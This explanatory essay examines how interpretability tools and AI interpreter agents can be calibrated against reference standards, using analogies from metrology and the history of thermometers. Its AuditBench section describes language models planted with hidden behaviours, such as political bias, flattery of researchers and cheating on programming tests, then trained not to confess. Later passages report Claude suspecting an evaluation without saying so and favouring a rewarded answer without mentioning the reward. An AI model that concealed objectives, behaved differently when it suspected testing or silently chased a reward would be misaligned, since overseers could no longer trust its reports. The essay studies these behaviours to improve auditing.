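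Linsinger and colleagues tested freeze-dried blood that serves as a standard for lead, mercury and other metals. Its producers had burst the blood cells, filtered out the debris, and added calcium and extra metals. These steps keep the standard uniform and stable, but they may also make it behave differently from fresh blood. To find out, the researchers had laboratories measure both materials by two methods, and compared

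D = B_standard − B_fresh

where B is the average difference between the two methods' results. If D is near zero, both methods respond to the standard as they do to fresh blood. In 35 of 40 comparisons, the researchers found no significant difference, though in many of these the uncertainty was too large to declare the standard commutable.

IUPAC's *commutability of a reference material* (2021) also defines commutability for a pair of methods, so a standard can be commutable for one pair but not another. *Commutability of Cytomegalovirus WHO International Standard in Different Matrices* reports this for standards made from virus grown in tissue culture. Still, a commutable standard can make tests agree more closely. *Assessment of WHO 07/202 reference material and human serum pools for commutability* reports that when manufacturers calibrated their tests for one blood protein to a shared commutable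 standard, the variation between tests on individual samples fell from 1.6–8.1 mg/L to 0.5–2.0 mg/L.

Calculating D doesn't require knowing the true amount of lead in the fresh blood. A researcher could therefore run a similar check on two interpreters by testing whether their scores differ by the same amount on the standard as on ordinary units. This still requires some way to score their answers on the ordinary units.

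### Networks compiled from programs

The surest way to know how a network works is to write it. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Their main example calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the text "x a c x", its two working parts produce these values:

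| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block: is this token "x"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention head: average of the row above, so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiler first represents the program as a graph of operations and works out every value each operation can produce. It then converts each operation into a ready-made network component, using feed-forward blocks for operations on single tokens and attention heads for operations that combine tokens. Next, it arranges the components in layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on, and gives every variable its own dimensions of the activation vector. Finally, it writes out the weights. The "x" network has 14 dimensions: 12 encode the input, and two hold the two rows of the table.

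The correct label for the feed-forward block is therefore almost certainly "marks tokens that are 'x'". Even the range of inputs is clear, because the network has a small fixed vocabulary and a maximum text length.

But these networks are very different from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of their weights and activations are zero and that they have no superposition. Lindner and colleagues can compress the variables into fewer dimensions, which creates superposition, but the parts of the network that contained only zeros before compression still contain only zeros.

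Gupta and colleagues instead train a new network to calculate its answers in the same way as the compiled one. They do this by swapping activations. Let M(b; V←s) be the output of a network M on text b when part V has the activations it would have had on text s. Apart from weighting, training minimises the sum of three losses:

loss[H(b; V←s), N(b; V′←s)] + loss[y, N(b; U←s)] + loss[y, N(b)]

H is the compiled network and N is the new one. V′ is the part of N that should do the job of V, U is a part that should do nothing, and y is the correct output for b.

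For example, let b be "a c a" and s be "x x x". The normal output for b is 0, 0, 0. Replacing the activations of the compiled network's feed-forward block with those from s changes the output to 1, 1, 1, although b contains no "x". The first loss trains the new network to give the same wrong output after the same swap. The second requires the output to stay at 0, 0, 0 when the swap is in a part that should have no role in the calculation, and the third requires correct answers without any swap. The researchers found that without the second loss, networks do some of the calculation in parts that should have no role.

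The collection has 86 such networks. The 16 that the researchers studied most closely passed every swap in the validation data, and their weights were distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network. However, setting the activations of some supposedly idle parts to zero changed the output. The researchers acknowledge that the known circuits may not be entirely accurate, but note that many in the field consider zeroing activations an unreliable test.

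The networks may also not be commutable for every pair of methods. On these networks, ACDC, which searches for circuits by intervening on activations, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which relies on gradients (how much the output changes per small change inside the network). The two had been about equal on earlier tests, which included circuits that people had worked out by hand, though those tests covered only a few tasks. Gupta and colleagues found that their networks had very small gradients, possibly because they had trained them to perfect scores. This could handicap a gradient-based method on these networks but not on others, much as freeze-drying could affect one blood test and not another. Small gradients can't be the whole explanation, because another gradient-based method did about as well as ACDC.

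### Testing agents on 163 known components

Benchmarks for descriptions in ordinary language began with functions rather than neural networks. In FIND, from 2023, the tool under test chooses inputs to a function, receives the outputs, and describes what the function does. The function's definition is a reliable answer to check the description against, but there are no activations to interpret. Gupta and colleagues considered FIND better for testing descriptions than their own collection of networks, which came without descriptions.

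Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) added the missing descriptions in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, covers 163 components (120 feed-forward blocks and 43 attention heads) in 84 of these networks. For each component, the researchers traced its job back to the original program, wrote a short description and assigned one of five role types. For instance, the block that marks "x" is an "indicator", and the head that takes the average is an "aggregator".

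An agent receives a network, five examples of inputs and outputs, and a list of the components that matter. For each component, it observes activations, proposes a hypothesis, and writes code to test it by intervening on the network. It also has to work out what the whole network does. Khan and colleagues ran the agent with four language models:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
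|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role type | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Quality of description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct account of the whole task | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without error | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The accuracies for role type are less impressive than they look. Of the 163 components, 72 are "mappers", 33 "combiners", 15 "indicators", 32 "aggregators" and 11 "routers". The last two add up to 43, the number of attention heads, so every head is probably one or the other. If so, a rule that calls every feed-forward block a mapper and every head an aggregator would be right 104 times out of 163, or 0.64, without looking inside any network. Qwen barely beat this baseline, and Claude's 0.79 is modestly better.

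The accuracy for the whole task has a similar weakness. On 31 of the tasks, Khan and colleagues also ran Claude Code, a general coding agent, without their procedure. It described the tasks just as accurately, but intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four others, it guessed the task from the examples and never loaded the network.

Quality of description is the most useful of these scores, and even the best models reached only about 0.6. In a sample of 17 components, nearly all of the three commercial models' hypotheses followed from what they had observed, but the models had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code failed to run. Claude's code usually ran but tested less of the hypothesis. In a network that flags spam keywords, for example, one agent proposed that a block combined information from earlier tokens, then designed a test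 that ignored this claim. Models have improved at coding since then, so some of these failures may be out of date.

The known answers don't depend on the agents, but the grading partly does, because two of the models under test, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, judged the descriptions. Khan and colleagues used the lower of the two scores, which limits self-preference, and checked the results against two people's judgments on 68 descriptions. Agreement beyond chance was 0.76, where 1 is perfect.

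Khan and colleagues then tried the agent on Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, using ten components that earlier work had linked to adding three numbers. There was no program to supply the answers, so the researchers worked out reference roles by hand using targeted interventions. Three people rated the descriptions.

| | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
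| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini, which had tied with Claude on the benchmark, often inferred that a component caused the answer because its activations correlated with the answer. If a partly correct description counts as half, Gemini's score minus Claude's was +0.01 on the benchmark and −0.70 on Llama. D measures this kind of discrepancy. The comparison is rough, because the graders differed and ten components of one circuit are not ten independent tests. Still, the benchmark score would have been a poor basis for choosing Gemini to interpret this circuit.

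### Models with planted behaviours

The networks in these benchmarks are tiny, and each performs a single task. Researchers can get a known answer in a capable model by training a finished one to do something unusual. In a 2025 exercise of this kind, three of four human teams found the hidden objective. But people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so researchers have begun to use AI agents instead.

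In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The team planted the behaviour in each model using either conversations that demonstrate it or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a milder or a harsher method. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

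The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time by chatting alone. The best tool, which had an auxiliary model write many openings for the subject model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or alter activations, such as SAEs and activation oracles, raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. They lowered it by about 4 points on models with the harsher training. On models trained with both demonstrations and the harsher training, no tool of any kind beat chatting by more than 2.1 points. A tool's measured value thus depends on how the reference model was trained. Sheshadri and colleagues advise testing tools on many kinds of models, since nobody knows which kind is most like a future frontier model.

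Some of these results may also overstate how well the tools work. According to the JCGM entry, a reference material can be used for calibration or for quality assurance in a given measurement, but not both. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the models, all with the milder training. Their main example of SAEs helping is one of those 12, a model with a hidden bias against regulating AI. The agent identified this bias in 8 of 16 runs with an SAE, compared with 1 of 16 without. The researchers used none of the models with the harsher training for development, so the tools' poorer results on those models are probably a better guide to how they would do on a new model.

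A planted behaviour is also a standard only for claims about what the model does. The researchers know that the model is biased against regulation, but not which features or neurons produce the bias. The SAE helped because it showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which gave the agent ideas for questions. Those labels could have helped even if they were inaccurate. In another model, which cheats on programming tests, the SAE found a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent didn't connect it to the cheating. AuditBench can therefore measure whether an audit succeeds, but not whether a feature's label is correct.

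It also lacks a blank, meaning a model with no planted behaviour. The agent is told to find the planted behaviour in each of the 56 models, so the success rates don't show how often it would report one in a normal model. This matters because one of the tools, which alters activations to make a model more honest, often made models claim faults they didn't have. Success fell to 22.3% with that tool.

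The most serious doubt concerns commutability. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that researchers had trained on narrow topics, such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in activations,

δ = average of (h_after − h_before)

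at each of the first five tokens. Although the texts had nothing to do with cakes, δ did. When the researchers converted it into words, they got "Culinary" and the Korean words for "art" and "science". When they added it to the model's activations during a request for a joke, the model wrote about cake baking instead.

An agent with this information identified the general topic of training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many prompts. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left few traces or none. An interpreter that does well on a planted behaviour may therefore be detecting a side effect of the planting, which wouldn't be there if the behaviour had arisen in normal training.

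Minder and colleagues suggest mixing unrelated text into the training data. When they added an equal amount, the agents could no longer reliably identify the topic, but the models also learned the false facts less well, especially the smallest Llama. The AuditBench results fit this pattern. The models trained on demonstrations were harder to audit, and ordinary conversations made up half of their training data. Their training differed in other ways too, so this is only suggestive.

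### Explanations that experts have published

Experts have already explained parts of some ordinary models, and using their explanations as the standard avoids the artificiality of planting anything in a model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) collected six such analyses and tested whether an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 would reach the same conclusions. GPT-5 compared the agent's explanations with the experts'. The agent did fairly well, and so did a simpler system in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and answered once.

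These results are hard to interpret, partly because Claude could already give some of the answers from memory. One of the six analyses, among the best-known results in the field, explains how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When the researchers asked Claude about it without providing data, Claude listed specific attention heads and their roles. For another task, it guessed an explanation close to the published one. Nothing in the agent's normal output revealed this. It never mentioned recognising the task, usually avoided the original paper's terms, and still made mistakes.

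To test how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues gradually replaced the experimental results with scrambled ones. Accuracy hardly changed until more than 70% of the mixture was noise, and then fell sharply. The fall shows that Claude used the evidence. Accuracy may have held up until then because Claude was falling back on memory, or because it could still recognise the pattern through the noise.

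The experts' answers are also less certain than they appear. One analysis describes an attention head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", meaning that at each token it attends to the one before. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples of general text. The previous token got the most attention in only 42% of them. The experts may still be right, because their label concerned the head's role in one task, and a head may behave differently elsewhere. But the published label doesn't mention this limit, so an agent that wrote a more accurate description could lose marks for it. The researchers propose a test that is based on swapping heads and needs no expert labels.

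Published analyses also don't come with an uncertainty estimate. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent rerun the code behind 30 pieces of interpretability research. Over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, and the agent found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed. AI agents had produced 20 of the 30 pieces, and a missing software package counts as a failure even if the conclusion is right, so the 90% figure is not an error rate for expert explanations. The results still suggest that someone should rerun an analysis before it is used as a standard.

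Memorisation can also make a reference standard less stable. The weights of GPT-2 will never change, but an analysis of them stops being a fair test once interpreters have learned it in training. Khan and colleagues left the best-known circuit out of their benchmark for this reason. They have since published their own answers, which future models may also learn. Compiled networks have an advantage because a laboratory can write new programs as needed and keep them private.

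### People as the reference

People can check labels on the units of an ordinary network, without building a special one. For early work on image models, people did their part in advance by outlining objects and textures in a collection of pictures. A method called Network Dissection then labelled each neuron with the concept whose outlines best matched the areas where the neuron was active. This works only for concepts in the collection, which lacks many of the animal species that later layers of an image classifier respond to.

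In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) replace the scorer with online workers, who say which pictures contain what the label names. The researchers then calculate the correlation between these answers and the neuron's activations. Earlier studies had shown people only the pictures that activated a neuron most. As the pets example showed, those pictures can't expose a label that is too broad.

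Workers make mistakes, however. On clear concepts such as "lizard", they were wrong about 13% of the time. If one picture in 1,000 contains a lizard, a worker with this error rate would wrongly report a lizard in about 130 of the others. The team therefore combines several workers' answers using Bayes' rule. If two workers both report a lizard, the probability that there is one is

P = (1 − η)² π / [(1 − η)² π + η² (1 − π)]

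where η is the error rate and π is the probability before anyone looked. With η = 0.13 and π = 0.01, P is 31%.

A better starting estimate makes the answers more useful. The team takes π from SigLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and also uses SigLIP to choose which pictures to show. If SigLIP puts the probability of a lizard at 50%, the same two answers raise it to 98%. In the version of *Beyond Top Activations* for the computer vision conference CVPR 2026, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues report that choosing pictures this way cuts the number needed about 13-fold. Combining the answers cuts the number of ratings per picture about threefold, so the total number of ratings falls about 40-fold.

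The saving makes the ratings somewhat less independent of the methods they evaluate. In the 2025 version, the best of five labelling methods had used SigLIP to write its labels. It still came first when the researchers left SigLIP's estimates out of the ratings, which is reassuring. But putting the estimates back nearly doubled its lead on one of the two networks, from 0.028 to 0.052, and changed which method came second on the other. A laboratory that wants a reference should also report the ratings without the model's estimates.

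Online workers can recognise a lizard, but may favour simple labels over technical ones they can't judge. The study covered only image models and only what activates a neuron. People could check in the same way whether an excerpt mentions a length of time, but they can't tell from reading the excerpt whether a feature makes the model more likely to deceive someone.

### Known answers and realistic models

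The correct explanation of a compiled network is known because its designer fixed how it works. Nobody does this for frontier models, which is why they are hard to explain. As reference models become more realistic, their designers control less of the network and so know less of the correct explanation. InterpBench models get their weights from training, so their circuits are slightly less certain than those of a compiled network. AuditBench starts from a capable model, and only the behaviour is known.

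| Candidate | Known answer and its uncertainty | Stability | Independence from the interpreter | Commutability with a frontier model's units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled network (Tracr) | Role of every part; almost certain | Good; new ones are easy to make | Full | Poor: mostly zeros, no superposition |
| Retrained network (InterpBench) | Role of each head and block; small doubt about idle parts | Good until models learn the answers | Full for the answers; models grade the descriptions | Doubtful: tiny, one task each |
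| Function without a network (FIND) | Whole function; almost certain | Good until models learn the answers | Full for the answers | None: no units to interpret |
| Planted behaviour (AuditBench) | Behaviour only; other quirks possible | Good until models learn the answers | Good, though a model judges the guesses | Doubtful: narrow training leaves traces |
| Published explanation | Role of parts; uncertainty not stated | Poor: models memorise it | Poor for well-known results | Better, but mostly from small, old models |
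| Online workers | Whether an input fits a label; 13% error on clear concepts | Depends on the workers | Good without a model's estimates | No substitute needed: they can rate the units themselves |

Gupta and colleagues defend simple standards as a minimum test. They argue that a method that can't find the right circuit in a tiny network won't give faithful results in a large one. This is plausible for methods that search for circuits, but it may not hold for agents that write explanations, since Claude and GPT-5.4 both did better on Llama than on the tiny networks. One possible reason is that a component in a language model does something people have written about, while a block in an artificial network may perform an arbitrary step that no one has described. If so, an interpreter's error rate on a simple standard could overestimate its error rate on ordinary units as easily as underestimate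 it.

A laboratory can test the same interpreters on several standards, from compiled programs to hand-checked parts of a real model. If the gaps between interpreters are about the same on every standard, the laboratory has some reason to apply the measured error rates to similar units elsewhere. If the interpreters' ranking reverses, as it did for Gemini and Claude, each error rate applies only to the standard on which it was measured.

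## Checking an interpreter where no standard exists

To calibrate an interpreter on a frontier model, a researcher needs correct descriptions of some parts of that model. But those descriptions usually come from an interpreter, which would itself have to be checked against known descriptions, and so on. Researchers can avoid this regress by using reference models with known answers, but any such model differs from a frontier model either in how it works or in how it acquired its behavior.

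The makers of the first thermometers also had no standard to check them against, yet laboratories now measure temperature to within thousandths of a degree.

### How thermometers got their scale

In his book *Inventing Temperature*, the philosopher of science Hasok Chang reconstructs how this happened, and a set of NYU lecture slides with the same title follows the book. The slides start in 1693, when the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked thermometers by his own standard, "without any agreement or reference to one another".

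The remedy was the fixed point, an event that always happens at the same temperature. A thermometer maker could write 0 where ice melts and 100 where water boils, then divide the gap into equal parts. But nobody could confirm that water always boils at the same temperature without already having a thermometer, and undisturbed water can get hotter than its usual boiling point before it boils.

Thermometers made this way agree at 0 and 100 because their makers set them to, but they disagree in between. When a mercury thermometer reads 50 °C, an alcohol one reads 44 and a water one reads 26. We can't see a temperature X, so we infer it from something we can see, such as a liquid's height Y, by a rule X = f(Y). Testing the rule would require values of X, which we know only through the rule. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. For an activation verbalizer, Y is the text and X is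 whatever the activation contains.

In 1772, Jean-André De Luc compared thermometer fluids by mixing water. He expected equal amounts of water at freezing and boiling point to end up halfway between the two, at 40 on his 80-degree scale. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so he chose mercury. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming. The chemist John Dalton doubted this, and testing it would have required a thermometer that both men trusted.

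In work from 1847, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test because the type of glass affected the reading. When an air thermometer showed 350 °C, two mercury thermometers showed 354.0 °C and 360.5 °C. Two air thermometers, filled with air at different densities, stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 °C. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) points out that this showed the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals but didn't prove it was correct. A thermometer containing a different gas differed from an air thermometer by almost 3 degrees near 320 °C.

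The agreement was informative because Regnault had varied the density, which could have affected the readings. Two mercury thermometers made from the same batch of glass would also have agreed, but their agreement would have shown very little. Explainers that all read the same ten excerpts are more like those two thermometers. A better counterpart to Regnault's test would be to train several verbalizers for one subject model, each with a warm start written by a different model, and compare their claims. The experiment with false summaries is a bad sign, but it was a much harsher test than Regnault's because its falsehoods were deliberate.

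Regnault even used mercury thermometers inside his air thermometer to find the temperature of the air in its thin tubes. The tubes held so little air that an error of a few degrees hardly mattered. An unreliable interpreter may also be good enough for jobs where errors matter little, such as choosing which transcripts a person should read first.

Later physicists improved the gas thermometer through successive corrections. Suppose theory shows that a thermometer reads 1% above the true temperature, and it reads 101. The correction should be 1% of the true temperature, but that is unknown, so physicists start with 1% of the reading. That gives 101 − 1.01, or 99.99. Using 99.99 to recalculate the correction gives 101 − 0.9999, or 100.0001, and further rounds converge on 100. Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. According to NYU, its first characteristic is respect for an existing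 system of knowledge, which the next stage then improves.

The procedure works in this example because the first reading was nearly right and a theory gave the size of the error. Interpreters have neither advantage, since many of a verbalizer's specific claims are unsupported and no theory predicts how wrong its text will be.

### Calibration as a model of the instrument

Even so, Tal (2017) argues in *Calibration* that calibration does not require a standard, though standards help keep large networks of measurements consistent. In Tal's view, calibrating an instrument means building a model of the measuring process, deriving predictions from it and testing them. The result of a measurement is then the range of values that makes the model most predictive and coherent.

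A measuring rod gets longer when it is warm, so a surveyor corrects its readings with an equation for thermal expansion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes a related practice in psychology, where traits such as anxiety have no standard sample to measure against. Psychologists check whether different tests of the same trait agree, and whether scores change as expected when an experimenter does something that should affect the trait.

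A comparable model of a verbalizer would separate the parts of a reading that come from the activation, from the style of the verbalizer's warm start, and from the verbalizer's own knowledge. Researchers have parts of such a model, such as Dingeto's finding that one model's activations hold much less information about specific facts than about general subject matter, but they can't yet use them to correct a reading as the surveyor does.

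The sociologist Harry Collins was more sceptical about calibration in general. His main example is Joseph Weber, who in 1969 claimed to be detecting about seven gravitational waves a day with a large aluminium bar. Six other experiments found none. Physicists had to know whether there were waves to detect before they could decide whose detector was good, but they needed a good detector to find that out. Collins called this the experimenters' regress.

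Weber's critics tried to settle the question by sending pulses of known energy into their own bars. They could detect the pulses, but Weber's method of analysis could not. Collins (1985) argues in *Changing Order* that this need not have ended the dispute, because one could question whether a pulse resembles a gravitational wave. Feiten recounts in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* that one researcher did question this, because the pulse acts on one end of the bar, whereas a wave would act on all of it. A metrologist would call this a doubt about commutability, and it also applies to testing interpreters on models with planted behaviours.

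Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied that the critics had much more evidence than the pulses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) reports that they exchanged data and programs, and still found nothing when they analysed their own data by Weber's preferred method. Weber had also admitted a programming error that produced false detections and had reported simultaneous signals from two detectors whose data were taken four hours apart.

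Franklin has the stronger argument, because someone can recognize a four-hour mismatch as an error without knowing whether gravitational waves exist. In the same way, a researcher can catch many of an interpreter's errors without a standard. However, this method is better for rejecting an instrument than for measuring its accuracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin also considered the gravitational-wave case atypical of physics. Interpretability may be closer to that case than to ordinary physics, since researchers have good reason to doubt that their test signals resemble real ones.

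### Why labels are harder than temperatures

People could tell hot from cold long before they had thermometers, and temperatures fall into a single order, so Regnault's predecessors had a rough check on any instrument. Temperature also has regular effects, such as making gases expand, which later theories could describe with equations.

A thermometer maker with two fixed points knows that any temperature between them must read between 0 and 100. Feature labels have no such order, so someone who knows that one feature responds to rivers and another to French verbs has learned nothing about a third.

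Regnault's test also assumes that a real property has only one value at a time. The descriptions "lengths of time" and "cooking times in recipes" can both be right for the same feature, depending on the cut-off. Some social science concepts have a similar problem. Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt argue that poverty, for example, has too many sides and depends too much on context to be measured on one scale without losing some of its meaning.

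A researcher can make the problem more like thermometry by asking a narrower question whose answers can be ordered, such as "How strongly does the model suspect that this is a test?" rather than "What is this activation about?"

### Raising and lowering a suspicion

Developers test how a model behaves before they release it, and the results may be misleading if the model can tell that it is being tested. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they could also suspect one without mentioning it. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and never mentioned a test. But the explanations from its natural language autoencoder, or NLA, included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

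Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not observe whether Claude really believed it was being tested, so they made three changes that should raise or lower that belief and checked whether the NLA's readings changed to match. For each transcript, they ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from Claude's replies. They counted the transcript as test-aware if a grading model found suspicion of a test in any of the 50 explanations.

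| Change | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests or real use | 16 evaluations, compared with coding sessions and user conversations | Above 5% on 10 evaluations; 4% on the coding sessions |
| Steering | A vector for "this is a test", added to or subtracted from the activations in six evaluations | Rose when added and fell when subtracted, in all six |
| Realism | Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound like ordinary requests | Equal or lower in all 11, though several differences were within noise |

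In seven of the ten evaluations above 5%, Claude never wrote down any suspicion. One realistic rewrite turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted help identifying it.

These results are good evidence that the readings carry information about something related to testing, but an explanation that doesn't involve belief comes close to predicting all three. Suppose the NLA reports a test whenever an activation contains the topic of testing. Evaluations look more like tests than user conversations do, and the rewritten prompts look less like tests, so the readings would change accordingly. Steering is harder to explain because the prompt stays the same. But the researchers made the steering vector by comparing a prompt that announces a test with one that doesn't, so the vector may add the topic as well as the belief.

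The coding sessions give this rival explanation some support. The NLA readings flagged two of the 50 sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations, which a model can discuss without thinking that it is being evaluated.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying topic and belief independently. Some prompts would discuss tests in an obviously real conversation, and others would be disguised tests with a single giveaway many pages earlier. If Claude's reply were the same neutral text in every case, as in the experiment on secret words, the wording near the activation couldn't explain any difference. Readings that tracked the giveaway rather than the topic would be much stronger evidence of belief.

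Even that would not calibrate the readings. Suppose they flag 20% of transcripts. The true proportion of aware transcripts would be

true share = (flagged share − f) / (d − f)

where d is the proportion of aware transcripts that the method flags and f is the proportion of unaware ones that it flags by mistake. If d is 0.40 and f is 0, the true share is 50%. If d is 0.90 and f is 0.04, it is about 19%. Either pair of values would let the readings rise and fall as predicted, and finding the right pair requires transcripts whose status is known.

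Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept this. They describe the readings as only directionally related to belief, and recommend using them to compare evaluations or conditions. The readings are like those of a thermoscope, an early instrument that showed that something had become hotter but not by how many degrees.

Comparing different evaluations is riskier than comparing two versions of the same one, because d may change. On the blackmail test, the NLA readings showed less awareness than Claude wrote down. The readings covered only fifty tokens of a reply with thousands, so they could easily miss the relevant passage, but even the explanations for tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. These transcripts are the closest the experiment has to cases with a known answer, and the NLA missed some of them.

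### Editing an explanation to change behaviour

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that biologists trust microscopes partly because they can interfere with what they see. If someone injects fluid into a cell and the image changes as expected, that is a reason to trust both the image and the microscope. An NLA allows a similar test, because its reconstructor can turn an edited explanation back into a vector.

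Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's explanation for the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that Claude had planned the rhyme. The researchers changed every "rabbit" in the explanation to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then calculated

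Δ = AR(edited explanation) − AR(original explanation)

where AR is the reconstructor, and changed the activation h at the line break to

h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The fraction gives Δ a length of 1, and α sets the size of the change. With α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation.

At that strength and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers put the success rate at roughly half, because some outputs were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". They also tried replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited explanation. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5 when they used an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

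A failed edit is therefore hard to interpret. The explanation may be wrong, the plan may sit in another layer or be spread over several tokens, or the reconstructor may be inaccurate. A successful edit is also limited evidence. The formula discards the original length of Δ, so researchers choose how large an edit to make, and the result doesn't show how strongly Claude had planned the rhyme. Adding a vector made from the word "mouse" might make the model more likely to write "mouse" even if it had no plan.

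The second experiment avoids this last problem. A user asked for a random odd number, but a line of code in the system prompt (the developer's instructions) showed a reward for even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's explanations did. The researchers edited the explanations to say that even numbers were penalized, and added the resulting vector at one token of the system prompt. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did, and every answer was still a number. The edit changed only words about reward, so it couldn't have worked just by promoting a word in the answer.

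This is better evidence that the explanation captured something Claude was using, but the set-up is fragile. Small changes to the prompt affected how often Claude gave even numbers, and the behaviour did not seem to recur when Claude was used through Anthropic's public interface.

Intervention can also reveal problems that don't show up in a reconstruction score. In Dingeto's artificial stories, a false word such as "market" helped the reconstructor by standing for something else. If someone changed "market" to "forest" and steered the model with the difference, the story probably wouldn't move to a forest. The rhyme, however, did change to match the edit's meaning, so "rabbit" probably wasn't a private code. That edit didn't test the rest of the explanation, including lines of verse the NLA quoted that weren't in the prompt.

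### Swapping parts that should do the same job

Haklay and colleagues use an intervention to test how an interpreter groups attention heads. If two heads do the same job, a researcher should be able to exchange their weights without much effect on the model. A head has one set of weights that determines where it looks and another that determines what it passes on. The researchers swap each set separately, measure how much the next-word predictions change, and use

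distance = ½ (√JSD_look + √JSD_pass)

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the predictions stay the same.

They then score each head by whether it is closer to its own group than to the nearest other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the head's average distance from the other heads in its group, and b is its average distance from those in the nearest other group. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, s is 0.5. A negative score means the head would fit better in the nearest other group. The table shows average scores for groups from three sources, with the agent running on Claude Opus 4.1. The last column is the rank correlation between a grouping's score and its agreement with the experts' groups.

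| Task | Random groups | Experts | Agent, average | Agent, best run | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the drink (GPT-2) | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| Who gets the drink (Pythia) | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Completing acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Contents of boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

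The experts' groups scored higher than random ones on all five tasks, and on four of them, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the experts'. The exception was the circuit with the doubtful "previous-token head", though one head among 14 is unlikely to explain the lack of correlation. Scores also varied a lot between runs, so the test could help a researcher choose the most coherent of several runs without consulting an expert.

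This method can't check the labels, however. An agent that grouped the heads correctly but labelled them all "French verbs" would still get a perfect score for grouping. The distances could also be misleading for heads in different layers. A head's weights suit the activations it normally receives, so two heads might do the same job and still fail when swapped.

### Evidence that the interpreter didn't produce

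Hacking also trusted microscopes because different kinds show the same structures. An optical microscope and an electron microscope have different flaws, so they are unlikely to produce the same false image. Similarly, a second source is more useful for checking an interpreter if its flaws differ from the interpreter's.

Training data meets this condition well, because the interpreter didn't produce it. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in other languages, the NLA's explanations led researchers to faulty training examples. The researchers looked at five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the explanations mentioned the right language well before the switch and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian case, replacing "vodka" in the prompt with "champagne" made no difference, so that word had not triggered the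 switch.

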